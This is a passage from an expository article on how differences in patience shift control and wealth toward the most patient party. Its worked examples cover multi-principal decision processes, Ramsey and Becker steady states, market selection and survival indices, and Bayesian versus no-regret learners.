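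When two discount factors are very close, the delay κ can become enormous. Bahmani and colleagues give an example with discount factors of n/(2n − 1) and (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which both approach one half as n grows. The less patient principal's possible gain is about 4n times the other's loss. With n = 10, the discount factors are 0.526 and 0.524, and κ is 761 (the paper prints 762). κ rises to 120,324 with n = 100 and to about 16.6 million with n = 1,000. The paper prints a figure ten times as large for n = 1,000 and has "40n" where the calculation gives 4n, but both look like misprints.

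These dates are so far off that the change of control hardly matters to anyone at the start. By step 761, both principals value a reward at less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ of its original value.

The delay does affect how long the plan takes to compute, though, because the agent has to work backward through every step before κ. Bahmani and colleagues therefore assume that discount factors are "reasonably spaced" and prove that the computing time is then at most polynomial in the size of the problem. They also tested the method on randomly generated problems, using a desktop computer. With two principals, the time grew in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. It also grew steadily as they raised the number of principals from 2 to 101.

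In another test with 30 states and two principals, the method took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, and about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. The paper calls the first case "almost identical patience", but Anna's discount factor is only 1.02 times Ben's. For the same stakes, κ would be about 13 times as large for them as for a pair with a ratio of 1.32.

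### Gradual drift and complete switches

In the orchard, Ben's share usually shrinks forever without reaching zero, while in the hotel Bob's influence ends in year 2. Whether the switch is complete depends on the list of options, not on whether the parties share a decision, as Alice and Bob do, or divide a resource, as Anna and Ben do.

Suppose Anna and Ben share a house and choose its temperature each year. Anna likes 18°C and Ben likes 22°C, and each person's discomfort is the square of the difference between the actual temperature and the one they like. If they can choose any temperature, the best setting is the average of 18 and 22, weighted by their effective weights. With equal starting weights, the best setting starts at 20°C, falls to 18.5°C after about 93 years and to 18.06°C after 200, and never reaches 18°C. If the thermostat has only whole degrees, the best setting reaches 18°C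 in year 94 and stays there.

Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, explains the difference by considering the smallest mistake the agent can make from the most patient party's point of view. With a finite number of states and actions, every action that isn't best for that party leaves them worse off by at least some minimum amount. As the weights shift, everyone else's possible gains eventually can't make up for even this minimum loss. With infinitely many options, mistakes can be arbitrarily small, so a small enough concession to Ben can always be worthwhile.

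The fishing village in Pakhnin's *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2021) faces a shared decision of this gradual kind. The villagers can't fence off the fish, so they must agree on a single harvest rate for the whole stock. As in the orchard, the group's discount factor rises toward that of its most patient member, but nobody ends up with nothing, because everyone shares the same stream of consumption.

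Dividing a resource can also lead to a complete switch, as when Ben's tolerance stayed constant and he ran out of fruit after 96 years. Pakhnin notes that less patient people stop consuming after a finite time if the value they put on their first bit of consumption has an upper limit.

A complete switch also requires every principal to discount the future. Feinberg and Shwartz point out in *Mixed Criteria* that there may be no best policy if one part of the objective is discounted and another depends only on the long-run average. Suppose Alice cares only about the hotel's average income over the long run. Delaying the expansion by another year doesn't lower that average, and it helps Bob. Whatever year they pick, the next year would be better, but never expanding would be worse than expanding in any year.

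The weight on future rewards doesn't have to fall at a constant rate. Carmon and Shwartz prove that a model with finitely many states and actions still has an optimal policy that eventually stops depending on the date if that weight is a weighted sum of ordinary discount functions, each with its own constant discount factor. With other weights, there may be no such policy. In one of their examples, which has only five states, the weight falls steadily except in every sixth period, when it is twice as high as it would otherwise be. The agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 3, after which it can choose again in two periods, and a reward of 4, after which it must wait four. They prove that no optimal policy in this example ever stops depending on the date.

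### Choices that cannot be undone

A party's growing weight helps it only if there are still decisions to make. Suppose Anna and Ben own a wood that gives each of them a benefit of 1 a year while it stands. Over all future years, that is worth 33.3 to Anna and 20 to Ben. If they cut it down, each gets 28 immediately and nothing afterwards. Anna then loses 5.3 and Ben gains 8, so with equal weights the best plan is to cut down the wood in the first year.

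Now suppose a law forbids felling for the first 20 years. Ben's gain from felling is 1.5 times Anna's loss, but after 20 years her effective weight is more than 1.5 times his, so the best plan is to keep the wood forever. The owners, their preferences and their starting weights are the same in both cases, but in the first case the decision came before Anna's effective weight was high enough to save the wood. Her effective weight still rises toward 100% after the wood is felled.

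The example with very close discount factors has the same feature. Chance determines when the agent reaches the one state where it has a choice. If it gets there before step κ, it takes an action that gives both principals a reward of 2 immediately, then gives the less patient principal 2 in every later step and the more patient one nothing. The agent can never reverse this choice.

The more patient principal loses little by their own valuation at the time of the choice. With n = 10, their total is 2 instead of 2.11, because the immediate payment makes up for nearly everything they give up later. Anna loses more, 16% of what the wood was worth to her.

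### What the less patient principals get

Bob loses very little from Alice's control of the hotel. His total under the best plan is 4.22, which is 94% of the 4.5 he would get if he decided everything. He does object when the expansion comes, because judged from that year, expanding is worth 2 to him and keeping the small hotel is worth 4.5. But a year later he earns $6 million a year instead of $3 million, and he wouldn't want to go back.

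If Bob's discount factor were 0.6, he would be less patient than Alice but would still agree with her to expand at once, since 0.6 is above 4/7. At 0.55 he would prefer to wait a year, but they would still expand at once, because he would gain only 0.15 from waiting and Alice would lose 0.67.

When the principals' interests conflict, the less patient ones influence only the decisions that make no difference to the most patient principal after the switch. If Alice doesn't mind what colour the lobby is, Bob can choose it forever. But Carmon shows that such exact ties seldom arise by coincidence. In a finite model where no two policies are equally good at every discount factor, ties occur at only a finite number of discount factors below any given limit less than 1.

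The less patient principal may not even get the early decisions. In two of Bahmani and colleagues' examples, the best plan follows the most patient principal's wishes from the first step. In one of these, the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.01, and the two totals are about 1,072 and 1. Equal weights on the totals favour the patient principal here, as they did Petra, but far more strongly, because a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 for the patient principal and about 1.01 for the other.

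A group can decide by voting instead of maximising a weighted sum. Pakhnin describes three people with different discount factors who must spread a fixed stock of shared consumption over three periods. If they can vote on every possible plan, no plan beats all the others. Even the favourite plan of the person with the middle discount factor loses to one that moves some consumption from the second period to the first and third, because the most patient person and the least patient person both prefer it.

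If the three people vote only on each person's favourite plan, the middle person's plan wins. That plan is Pareto-optimal, but it puts all the weight on the middle person, so the most patient person never gains any influence.

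## How markets move wealth to the most patient

Trade can lead Anna and Ben to the same outcome as an efficient plan, without a planner or a vote. If each owns part of the orchard and they can borrow and lend freely, Ben borrows from Anna, and his repayments give her a growing share of the harvest. How poor Ben becomes depends on how much of his future income he can borrow against.

### Wealth in place of welfare weights

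In a *competitive equilibrium*, every household buys its favorite affordable consumption plan, and at the going prices, total planned consumption equals the total available. Markets are *complete* if households can trade claims on consumption at every date and in every possible state of the world. Households could make all these trades at the start, but Blume and Easley note that trading short-term claims in every period can achieve the same result. When nothing is uncertain, as in the orchard, one-year loans are enough.

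With complete markets, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. Economists call this the first welfare theorem, and the proof is short. Suppose some other division of the fruit made Ben better off and Anna no worse off. Ben would have bought his part of it if he could, so it must cost more than his wealth. Anna's part must cost at least as much as her wealth, or she could have bought it and had something left for extra fruit. Together, the two parts would then cost more than all the fruit in the orchard, which is impossible because they contain no more fruit than the orchard yields. (With endless harvests, the proof also needs their total value to be finite.)

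Everything that holds for all Pareto-optimal plans therefore holds for the market too, including the shift toward the most patient party. A household's initial wealth takes the place of its welfare weight. With logarithmic utility, each household spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth every year, so its λ is proportional to

(1 − β) × initial wealth

If Anna owns 1% of the orchard at the start, her weight is only 0.6%, because she spends a smaller fraction of her wealth than Ben does. She becomes as rich as Ben after about 221 years and eats as much as he does after about 245.

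If Anna and Ben start as equal owners, neither envies the other's plan, because each can afford the other's plan but prefers their own. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019) proves this for households with equal wages and equal initial capital.

### Saving and the interest rate

Whether a household's wealth grows depends on how its discount rate compares with the interest rate. Suppose the interest rate is 4%. If Anna gives up one crate this year, she gets 1.04 crates next year. She values these at 0.97 × 1.04, or about 1.009 crates today, so she gains by waiting. Ben values them at only 0.95 × 1.04, or 0.988 crates today, so he would rather eat the crate now.

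In general, a household with steady wages and a steady interest rate r builds up wealth if β(1 + r) is above 1 and runs it down if it is below 1. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, state the same rule for capital that wears out, where r is the return after depreciation. With interest paid once a year, Anna builds up wealth if r is above 3.09%, and Ben does if r is above 5.26%. These thresholds are slightly higher than their discount rates of 3.05% and 5.13% because the discount rates assume continuous compounding.

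If outside forces fixed the interest rate at 4%, every household with a dividing line below 4% would grow richer without limit, as Hayashi points out, and every household with a higher one would lose its wealth. Households of differing patience could then all grow richer, provided their dividing lines were below 4%. But in a closed economy, saving changes the interest rate.

In the orchard, the price of next year's fruit in terms of this year's is the average of Anna's and Ben's discount factors, weighted by how much each eats. If they start as equal owners, with Anna eating 37.5 crates and Ben 62.5, a crate next year costs 0.9575 crates today, so the interest rate is 4.4%. Anna lends and Ben borrows because that rate is above her discount rate and below his. As Anna's share of the fruit grows, the interest rate falls toward her discount rate of 3.09%.

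Ben's half of the harvest is 50 crates a year, and in the first year he borrows another 12.5 crates from Anna. Around year 130, when the interest rate is 3.3%, he eats 10 crates and gives Anna the other 40. In the long run, his debt approaches 1,617 crates, the full value of his future harvests at an interest rate of 3.09%.

The fruit doesn't keep, so one person can save only if the other borrows. With capital, such as barns and mills, the whole economy can save. Suppose Anna and Ben produce grain, which they can eat or turn into capital that never wears out. A third of the output goes to the owners of the capital, and Anna and Ben split the rest equally as wages. They start with 583 units of capital, half each, and produce 92 units of grain a year. The interest rate is 5.26%, which is exactly Ben's dividing line.

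The economy then changes in four steps.

1. The interest rate is above Anna's line of 3.09%, so she saves and the capital stock grows.
2. Each further unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, so the interest rate falls.
3. Once the rate is below 5.26%, Ben prefers to consume more now and less later, and he starts to run down his wealth.
4. Anna keeps saving until the rate reaches 3.09%, where she is content to keep her consumption constant. Ben's line is still well above the rate.

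By then the economy has 1,293 units of capital and produces 120 units of grain a year. A third household with a dividing line of 4% would build up wealth at first, then start to lose it when the interest rate fell below 4%.

Anna's saving raises Ben's wage from 31 to 40, because more capital makes his work more productive. But at the start he also received 15 units a year from his own capital, for a total income of 46. His consumption ends up at 40 or lower, depending on how much he can borrow.

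### Ramsey's two classes

The last page of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) contains the first formal account of where this process leads. Ramsey had called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" at the start of the article, but he wanted to know what would happen if families discounted them at different rates.

He supposed that families live forever, that each has a constant discount rate, and that the amount of labour is fixed. The interest rate is the extra income from one more unit of capital. He also supposed that every family reaches "bliss", the highest utility it can conceive of, at some finite income x₁, and that nobody can live on less than x₂.

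When the economy has settled down, a family whose discount rate is below the interest rate must be in bliss, since otherwise its spending would still be rising. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate must be at subsistence, since otherwise its spending would still be falling. Total income is therefore

number of thrifty families × x₁ + number of other families × x₂

Since total income and the interest rate both depend on the amount of capital, this equation generally has a single solution. Society splits into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

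In Ramsey's version, more than one kind of family can be thrifty. Suppose three families have discount rates of 2%, 4% and 8%, bliss requires an income of 18, subsistence requires 4, and total income is twice the square root of the capital stock. The economy settles at 400 units of capital, an income of 40 and an interest rate of 5%. The first two families are in bliss and the third is at subsistence. The most patient family stops saving once it reaches bliss, because it has no use for more income, so it doesn't push the interest rate down to 2%.

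Without a bliss point, the most patient family would keep saving as long as the interest rate was above its discount rate. The family with a discount rate of 4% would eventually join the poor. Later economists dropped the bliss point, so in their models only the most patient end up rich.

Ramsey described the improvident as borrowing as much as they can. For simplicity, he assumed they can borrow until the interest leaves them just enough to stay alive. He expected saving to be slow, and thought that even a society whose members all had the same discount rate might take centuries to reach its final state.

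He also considered people who live for a limited time, care nothing for their heirs, and start and end their working lives without capital. The impatient borrow when young and repay when old, so they are in debt on average, but no permanent classes form because each generation starts afresh.

### Becker's households, who cannot borrow

More than fifty years later, Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the conjecture for households that can't borrow against future wages, so their wealth can't fall below zero. In this model, a fixed number of households live forever, and one is more patient than all the others. None has a bliss point, and all foresee future wages and interest rates correctly, so wrong beliefs don't affect the outcome. They can consume or invest a single good, and the return on capital falls as the stock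 grows.

This economy has exactly one steady state. Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015) prove this in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, following Becker's original argument. For Anna and Ben, the proof rules out every interest rate except 3.09%.

- If the rate were higher, Anna would want her consumption to keep rising, so the economy couldn't be in a steady state.
- If it were lower, both of them would run down their wealth until they had none, and the economy's capital would have no owner.
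- At 3.09%, Anna is willing to hold a constant amount of capital. Ben would run down any capital he had, so in a steady state he has none.

Anna therefore owns all 1,293 units of capital. She receives 40 units of grain in wages and 40 in interest, and consumes 80. Ben owns nothing, but still consumes his wage of 40.

The steady state is the same however much capital each of them starts with. Even if Ben owned all the capital at first and Anna had only her wages, she would own all of it in the steady state.

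However, this result assumes a fixed set of households. Bouché and Pakhnin find in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient households can keep some capital when new households continually arrive with none.

### What borrowing does to the impatient

Truman Bewley studied the case of complete markets in *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory* (1982). "Turnpike theory" deals with economies that approach the same long-run path from different starting points. In Bewley's model, a finite number of consumers live forever and trade at separate dates without Becker's borrowing limit. In the long run, the most patient consumer gets nearly all the consumption, and everyone else's tends to zero.

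Ben's wages are just as high in Bewley's case as in Becker's. But with complete markets he can sell his future wages, and because he is impatient, he does. Eventually nearly everything he earns goes to Anna in interest.

Becker, Borissov and Dubey connect the two cases by letting households borrow against their next N years of wages. In the steady state, every household except the most patient one borrows as much as it can and consumes

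(most patient household's β)ᴺ × its wage

Ben's discount factor doesn't appear in this formula, so a household only slightly less patient than Anna would end up just as poor as Ben, although it would take longer.

The table shows the steady state for different borrowing limits. In every row the interest rate is 3.09% and Anna owns all 1,293 units of capital.

| Years of wages Ben can borrow against | Ben's debt to Anna | Ben's consumption | Anna's consumption |
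|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Becker) | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 39 | 38.8 | 81.2 |
| 10 | 340 | 29.5 | 90.5 |
| 30 | 775 | 16.0 | 104.0 |
| 100 | 1,232 | 1.9 | 118.1 |
| No limit (Bewley) | approaches 1,293 | approaches 0 | approaches 120 |

Easier credit doesn't change total output or total consumption in the steady state, but it makes the division more unequal. Becker and colleagues link this to Irving Fisher's 1930 idea that the loan market redistributes wealth from the impatient to the patient.

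Easier credit also has a benefit for Ben that the table leaves out, which is what he consumed when he took on the debt. Suppose his equally impatient cousin Carl moves to this economy after it has reached its steady state. Carl has 647 units of capital, earns a wage of 40 and has logarithmic utility, and the economy is now so large that his choices don't affect the interest rate. His income is 60 in the first year. His consumption follows one of these two paths.

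| Year | Carl can't borrow | Carl can borrow without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 100 |
| 20 | 61 | 66 |
| 40 | 40 | 43 |
| 100 | 40 | 12 |
| 200 | 40 | 1.6 |

If Carl can't borrow, he uses up his capital in about 40 years and then lives on his wage. If he can borrow, he consumes more than this for the first 44 years and less in every year after that. Judged from the start, the right to borrow is worth about as much to him as 3% more consumption every year.

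Becker's steady state is therefore not Pareto-optimal. Ben and Anna would both gain if she lent him one unit of grain now and he repaid 1.04 units next year, but the borrowing limit forbids the loan. The first welfare theorem doesn't apply because there is no market for Ben's future wages. The limit protects his later consumption by preventing trades he would like to make now.

For a single lifetime, a limit between these two extremes seems most realistic, since few lenders would accept wages decades away as security. If Carl stands for a family, borrowing without limit also lets him pledge the wages of unborn descendants. If heirs don't honour such debts, impatient families should still end up owning no capital, but their consumption need not fall to almost nothing.

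### Whether the economy reaches the steady state

An economy that reaches Becker's steady state would stay there, but showing that it gets there is harder. According to Becker and colleagues, Becker and Ciprian Foias found in 1987 that the capital stock can fail to settle down when households make decisions at separate dates and can't borrow. They also found that this can't happen if total income from capital always rises with the capital stock. Anna and Ben's grain economy meets this condition because capital always earns a third of output there.

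Becker and colleagues construct a similar example for two households that can borrow against two periods of wages. The capital stock alternates forever between 0.94 and 1.13. One unit of capital returns 8 units in one period and half a unit in the next. The patient household's discount factor is 0.5, so its dividing line is a return of 2 units, which is exactly the geometric mean of the two returns (8 × 0.5 = 2 × 2). The interest rate never converges, but the patient household owns all the capital in every period, and the other household always borrows as much as it can.

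In 2013, Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger proved that in Ramsey's original continuous-time setting, the most patient household owns all the capital from some date onward. This holds in every equilibrium with a finite number of households that live forever, differ in patience and can't borrow. Becker and colleagues proved a weaker result for economies with discrete time periods and looser borrowing limits. If the capital stock converges, it converges to the steady state, and after some date everyone except the most patient household stays at the borrowing limit.

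## How accurate beliefs compete with patience

So far, everyone has known how much fruit or grain to expect. When the future is uncertain, people can disagree about what will happen and bet against each other. Wealth then tends to move toward whoever forecasts better. A person's patience and accuracy combine into a single number. In a bounded economy with complete markets, anyone whose number is below the highest ends up with almost nothing. A more patient person whose mistakes are small enough can therefore outlast a better forecaster.

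### The market selection hypothesis

The *market selection hypothesis* is the claim that competition moves resources to those who make rational decisions. For investors, this usually means those with correct beliefs.

The early versions were about firms. Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm survives by making a profit, whether through skill or luck, and only has to do better than its actual rivals. In a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, that economists could simply assume firms maximise profits. (The general argument is often credited to him, but Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, call this incorrect.)

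Later work found problems with Friedman's conclusion. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount of its earnings, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it.

Three papers proved theorems about the hypothesis for investors. In the first, *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Blume and Easley modelled investors who follow fixed rules for saving and betting. If everyone saves at the same rate, all the wealth eventually goes to those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which they do by betting on each outcome in proportion to its true probability. But if nobody follows this rule, an investor with correct beliefs and a different attitude to risk can lose everything to one with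 wrong beliefs.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let investors choose how much to save. He assumed complete markets, equal discount factors and at least some investors with correct expectations. Under these conditions, investors who make inaccurate predictions are always driven out of the market, whatever their attitude to risk.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal plan in a bounded economy and allowed discount factors to differ. They found that discount factors and beliefs together determine who survives. They also gave examples in which the hypothesis fails because markets are incomplete.

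All three papers are mainly about beliefs and whether prices come to reflect the truth, with differences in patience as a complication. But the 2006 result also applies to people who agree about everything and differ only in patience. In that case, it gives the outcome that Anna and Ben reached in the orchard.

### Deriving the survival index

Suppose a fair coin now decides each year which half of Anna and Ben's orchard bears fruit. The north half yields 100 crates after heads, and the south half yields 100 after tails. The total never changes, but Anna and Ben can bet on the coin by trading claims to fruit from each half.

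In an efficient plan, λβᵗ times the value of an extra crate used to be the same for everyone. With uncertainty, each person also multiplies by the probability they gave at the start to the sequence of tosses that has occurred. If we call these probabilities P₁ for Anna and P₂ for Ben, the condition becomes

λ₁β₁ᵗP₁u′(c₁) = λ₂β₂ᵗP₂u′(c₂)

Rearranging gives

u′(c₂) / u′(c₁) = (λ₁/λ₂) × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × (P₁/P₂)

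This is the formula from the orchard with one new factor, P₁/P₂. If Anna gave the actual sequence a higher probability than Ben did, she gets more fruit, because she was willing to give up more for fruit in that case.

To see how this factor grows, suppose Anna believes that each toss lands heads with probability q. After t tosses with h heads, P₁ is qʰ(1 − q)ᵗ⁻ʰ, so

(1/t) ln P₁ = (h/t) ln q + (1 − h/t) ln(1 − q)

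By the law of large numbers, the share of heads, h/t, tends to ½. The right-hand side therefore tends to ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q). For someone with correct beliefs, it is always ln ½, which is the highest possible limit. Anna's shortfall from it is the *relative entropy* of her beliefs. In general, if outcome s has true probability pₛ and someone gives it probability qₛ, their relative entropy is

I = the sum over all outcomes of pₛ ln(pₛ/qₛ)

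It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise.

We can now take the logarithm of the efficiency condition and divide by t. The term with the welfare weights shrinks to nothing, which leaves

(1/t) ln[u′(c₂)/u′(c₁)] → (ln β₁ − I₁) − (ln β₂ − I₂)

Each bracket is one person's *survival index*, ln β − I. (Yan's index has the opposite sign, so in his paper the person with the lowest index dominates.) If Anna's index is higher than Ben's, then with probability one u′(c₂)/u′(c₁) grows without limit and, as before, Ben's consumption tends to zero. Chance can interrupt this process only temporarily.

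### How wrong a patient trader can be

Suppose Ben, whose discount factor is 0.95, knows that the coin is fair. His index is ln 0.95, or −0.0513. Anna's discount factor is 0.97, but she may be wrong about the coin. The table shows what happens for different beliefs. Its fourth column gives the discount factor at which someone with correct beliefs would have the same index.

| Anna's probability of heads | Relative entropy | Anna's index | Equivalent discount factor | In the long run |
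|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.0305 | 0.970 | Ben vanishes |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | −0.0355 | 0.965 | Ben vanishes |
| 0.59 | 0.0165 | −0.0469 | 0.954 | Ben vanishes |
| 0.601 | 0.0208 | −0.0513 | 0.950 | Tie |
| 0.65 | 0.0472 | −0.0776 | 0.925 | Anna vanishes |

Anna can overestimate the chance of heads by ten percentage points and still drive out Ben, who has it exactly right. For a fair coin, the tie comes where

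2q − 1 = √(1 − (β₂/β₁)²)

A larger gap in patience allows much larger mistakes. Petra could then put the chance of heads at 0.75 and still outlast Ida, even if Ida knew the true chance.

Small mistakes do little harm because relative entropy rises roughly with the square of the error. Being wrong by one percentage point is like having a discount rate 0.02 percentage points higher, while being wrong by ten points is like having one about 2 percentage points higher. Mistakes about rare events can do far more harm, and anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses everything at once.

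How much patience it takes to offset a mistaken belief also depends on how often there is something to bet on. Anna's patience gives her the same advantage each year however many tosses there are, but her mistake puts her at a disadvantage on every toss. She would tie with Ben if she put the chance of heads at about 0.53 with one toss a month, or at about 0.506 with a toss on each of 250 trading days a year. In a market with frequent bets, a small but persistent bias can therefore outweigh a sizeable difference in patience.

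Chance makes these effects slow to appear. If Anna believes the probability is 0.59, her consumption gains on Ben's by an average of about 0.4% a year, but each toss shifts the ratio by about 18% one way or the other. With logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, there is still about a 30% chance that Ben consumes more than Anna in year 500. Her average accumulated gain takes about 7,000 years to reach twice the typical effect of luck.

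Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, list this kind of case among the ways the hypothesis can fail. If discount factors and beliefs are correlated so that the best forecasters are impatient, wealth can end up with people who forecast badly.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The survival index leaves out curvature because the right-hand side of the efficiency condition contains only welfare weights, discount factors and probabilities. Curvature does affect how much people are willing to bet. As in the case without uncertainty, it also affects how fast a person's consumption falls, but not whether consumption tends to zero.

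Attitudes to risk mattered in the 1992 paper because investors couldn't adjust their saving. When they can, a cautious investor won't be driven out by a bold one if both have correct beliefs and are equally patient. The harvest is 100 crates whichever way the coin lands, so once they have insured each other against the toss, they have no reason to bet.

Bold investors with wrong beliefs may earn more on average and still be ruined. Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in the early 1990s that "noise traders", who trade on mistaken beliefs, could do well because they take more risk. Blume and Easley reply with a model in which each person repeatedly bets on their own coin, and a correct bet pays back twice the stake.

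Suppose the coins land heads 60% of the time, and leave aside what people consume. A bettor with logarithmic utility who knows the true chance puts 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails, for an average gain of 4% a round. An overconfident bettor who thinks the chance is 90% puts 90% on heads and gains 16% a round on average. But after a typical ten rounds, with six heads and four tails, the accurate bettor's wealth is up 22%, while the overconfident bettor has 5% of theirs left. The overconfident bettor's average is high because of the rare cases in which heads comes up unusually often.

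DeLong and his co-authors thought those lucky few could help noise traders survive as a group. Blume and Easley show that this is possible only if there are infinitely many noise traders. In the example, about one overconfident bettor in 400 is ahead after 100 rounds, and fewer than one in a billion after 500.

Curvature does matter if the harvest grows without limit. If g is the average growth rate, the index becomes

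ln β − I + (1 − γ)g

Apart from the term for beliefs, this ranks people the same way as the earlier rule that the lowest ρ + γg wins. In a growing economy, someone with wrong beliefs can win even without being more patient. David is less patient than Clara but has lower curvature, and with a harvest that grows by 2% a year, his index is 0.02 higher than hers. If Clara knew that a coin was fair, David could therefore put the chance of heads at 0.59 and still end up with nearly everything.

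### Wealth shares as probabilities

With logarithmic utility, we can follow the shift toss by toss. Each person divides their savings between the two kinds of claim according to their own probabilities. Suppose Ben and Fay are equally patient, start with equal wealth and trade with each other. Ben knows the coin is fair, but Fay thinks heads has probability 0.7.

1. Ben puts half of his savings on heads and Fay puts 70% of hers on heads, so together they put 60% on heads.
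2. The price of a crate to be delivered after heads is therefore 0.6 of the price of a crate to be delivered either way. This is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.
3. If the coin lands heads, Ben's share of wealth becomes 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 42%, and Fay's becomes 58%. If it lands tails, Ben has 62.5% and Fay has 37.5%.

Suppose an observer who doesn't trade thinks Ben and Fay are equally likely to be right about the coin. After seeing heads, the observer uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The observer now gives Ben's hypothesis a probability of 42% and Fay's 58%. These probabilities equal Ben's and Fay's wealth shares, and the two continue to match after every further toss. The price also matches the observer's probability that the next toss will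 be heads. After one toss of heads, both rise to 0.617.

Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner", although nobody in it needs to learn. Ben and Fay never change their beliefs, but prices still move toward the truth because Ben grows richer and his belief counts for more in the average. Norman describes the same movement of consumption shares with the *replicator dynamics* of evolutionary game theory, in which a type becomes more common when it does better than average.

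If traders differ in patience, we also multiply each trader's share by their discount factor every year before rescaling, as in the earlier rule for effective weights. It is as if the observer gave the more patient trader's hypothesis a little extra weight every year for a reason unrelated to the coin.

This bonus can make prices wrong forever. If Anna believes the chance of heads is 0.59, she eventually owns nearly everything, and the price of fruit after heads settles at 0.59 times the price of certain fruit. Ben knows that the coin is fair, and he profits from Anna's mistake by buying underpriced fruit after tails. These bets increase his wealth relative to hers by about 1.6% a year on average. But he spends a larger part of his wealth every year than she does, which lowers his relative wealth by about 2.1% a year.

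Prices can also be wrong because nobody knows the truth. If everyone is equally patient and one person's beliefs are closest to the truth, prices converge to that person's beliefs. An average of traders' beliefs may be more accurate for a while. If one trader thinks a fair coin has a 0.4 probability of landing heads and another thinks 0.55, a mixture of the two can give exactly 0.5, but selection then removes the less accurate trader and prices converge to 0.55. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* gives conditions under which averaging can keep prices accurate. In its model, some traders base their beliefs partly on the market consensus, though not in a fully rational way.

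### What it costs to learn

Real investors change their minds when they see evidence. Suppose Anna knows nothing about the coin at first and treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then tells her to estimate the chance of heads at the next toss as

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

Her estimate converges to ½, but she makes poor bets while she learns. Ben knows the truth from the start, so he wins some of her wealth in the early years.

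Anna's disadvantage from having to learn is the gap ln P₂ − ln P₁, which measures how much more probable Ben thought the actual tosses were than Anna did. The table compares this gap with her advantage from patience. The figures are for logarithmic utility, equal starting weights and the worst case for Anna, in which there are exactly as many heads as tails.

| Year | Advantage from patience | Cost of learning | Anna's share of the fruit |
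|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 31% |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.75 | 33% |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 50% |
| 200 | 4.17 | 2.43 | 85% |
| 500 | 10.42 | 2.88 | over 99.9% |

Anna's advantage from patience grows in proportion to time, while her disadvantage from having to learn grows only with the logarithm of time, because her mistakes get smaller as she learns. The advantage therefore eventually outweighs the disadvantage, however small the difference in discount factors. But if the discount rates differed by only 0.01 percentage points, Anna would need more than 50,000 years to catch up.

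In Blume and Easley's general formula, a Bayesian who has to estimate d unknown quantities accumulates a total relative entropy of about (d/2) ln t after t periods. For the coin, d is 1, and for a six-sided die it is 5. If two equally patient Bayesians both learn the truth, the one who had fewer quantities to estimate still drives out the other, because the difference between their totals also grows without limit. Averaged over time, both totals tend to zero, so the survival index alone doesn't determine which of two equally patient learners wins.

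None of this helps someone who has ruled out the truth. If Anna considers only 0.65 and 0.8 as possible probabilities of heads, she becomes increasingly certain that it is 0.65. Her mistakes then stop shrinking, their cumulative effect grows in proportion to time, and Ben drives her out as in the table of fixed beliefs.

### When indices tie

When Anna and Amy were equally patient and nothing was uncertain, their shares stayed constant. With uncertainty, two people can have the same survival index but different beliefs, and their shares then swing back and forth forever.

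Suppose two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility start with equal wealth and bet on a fair coin. One thinks heads has probability 0.6 and the other thinks 0.4, so they are equally wrong. Each toss multiplies or divides the ratio of their wealth by 1.5. A quite normal result after 100 tosses is 55 heads and 45 tails, which would leave the first trader with about 98% of the wealth. A similar run of tails would reverse this. Blume and Easley prove that each trader's share here comes arbitrarily close to 100% again and again. Both traders survive, and the price keeps moving between 0.4 and 0.6.

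A less patient trader with correct beliefs can also vanish when tied on the index with several more patient traders who are wrong in different directions. This can happen if each year has at least four possible outcomes. The running totals of good and bad luck form a random walk, which with four outcomes moves in three dimensions. Such a walk eventually leaves any region around its starting point for good. The further away it is, the more the outcomes so far favour one of the extreme beliefs over the moderate, correct one. From some date on, prices then never come close to reflecting the true probabilities.

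### Bayesians against no-regret algorithms

Bayesian learning starts from a set of hypotheses. Computer scientists often prefer methods that need no hypotheses about how outcomes arise, and they judge these methods by their *regret*. An investor's regret is the extra growth in the logarithm of wealth that the best fixed portfolio, chosen in hindsight, would have produced. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per period tends to zero.

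Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, put the two kinds of learner in the same market. All the investors save at the same rate, so patience plays no part. The price each one pays is the same, so it cancels out when we compare two of them, and at every date

ln(wealth₁/wealth₂) = regret₂ − regret₁ + a constant

where the constant depends on their starting wealth. An investor therefore survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount.

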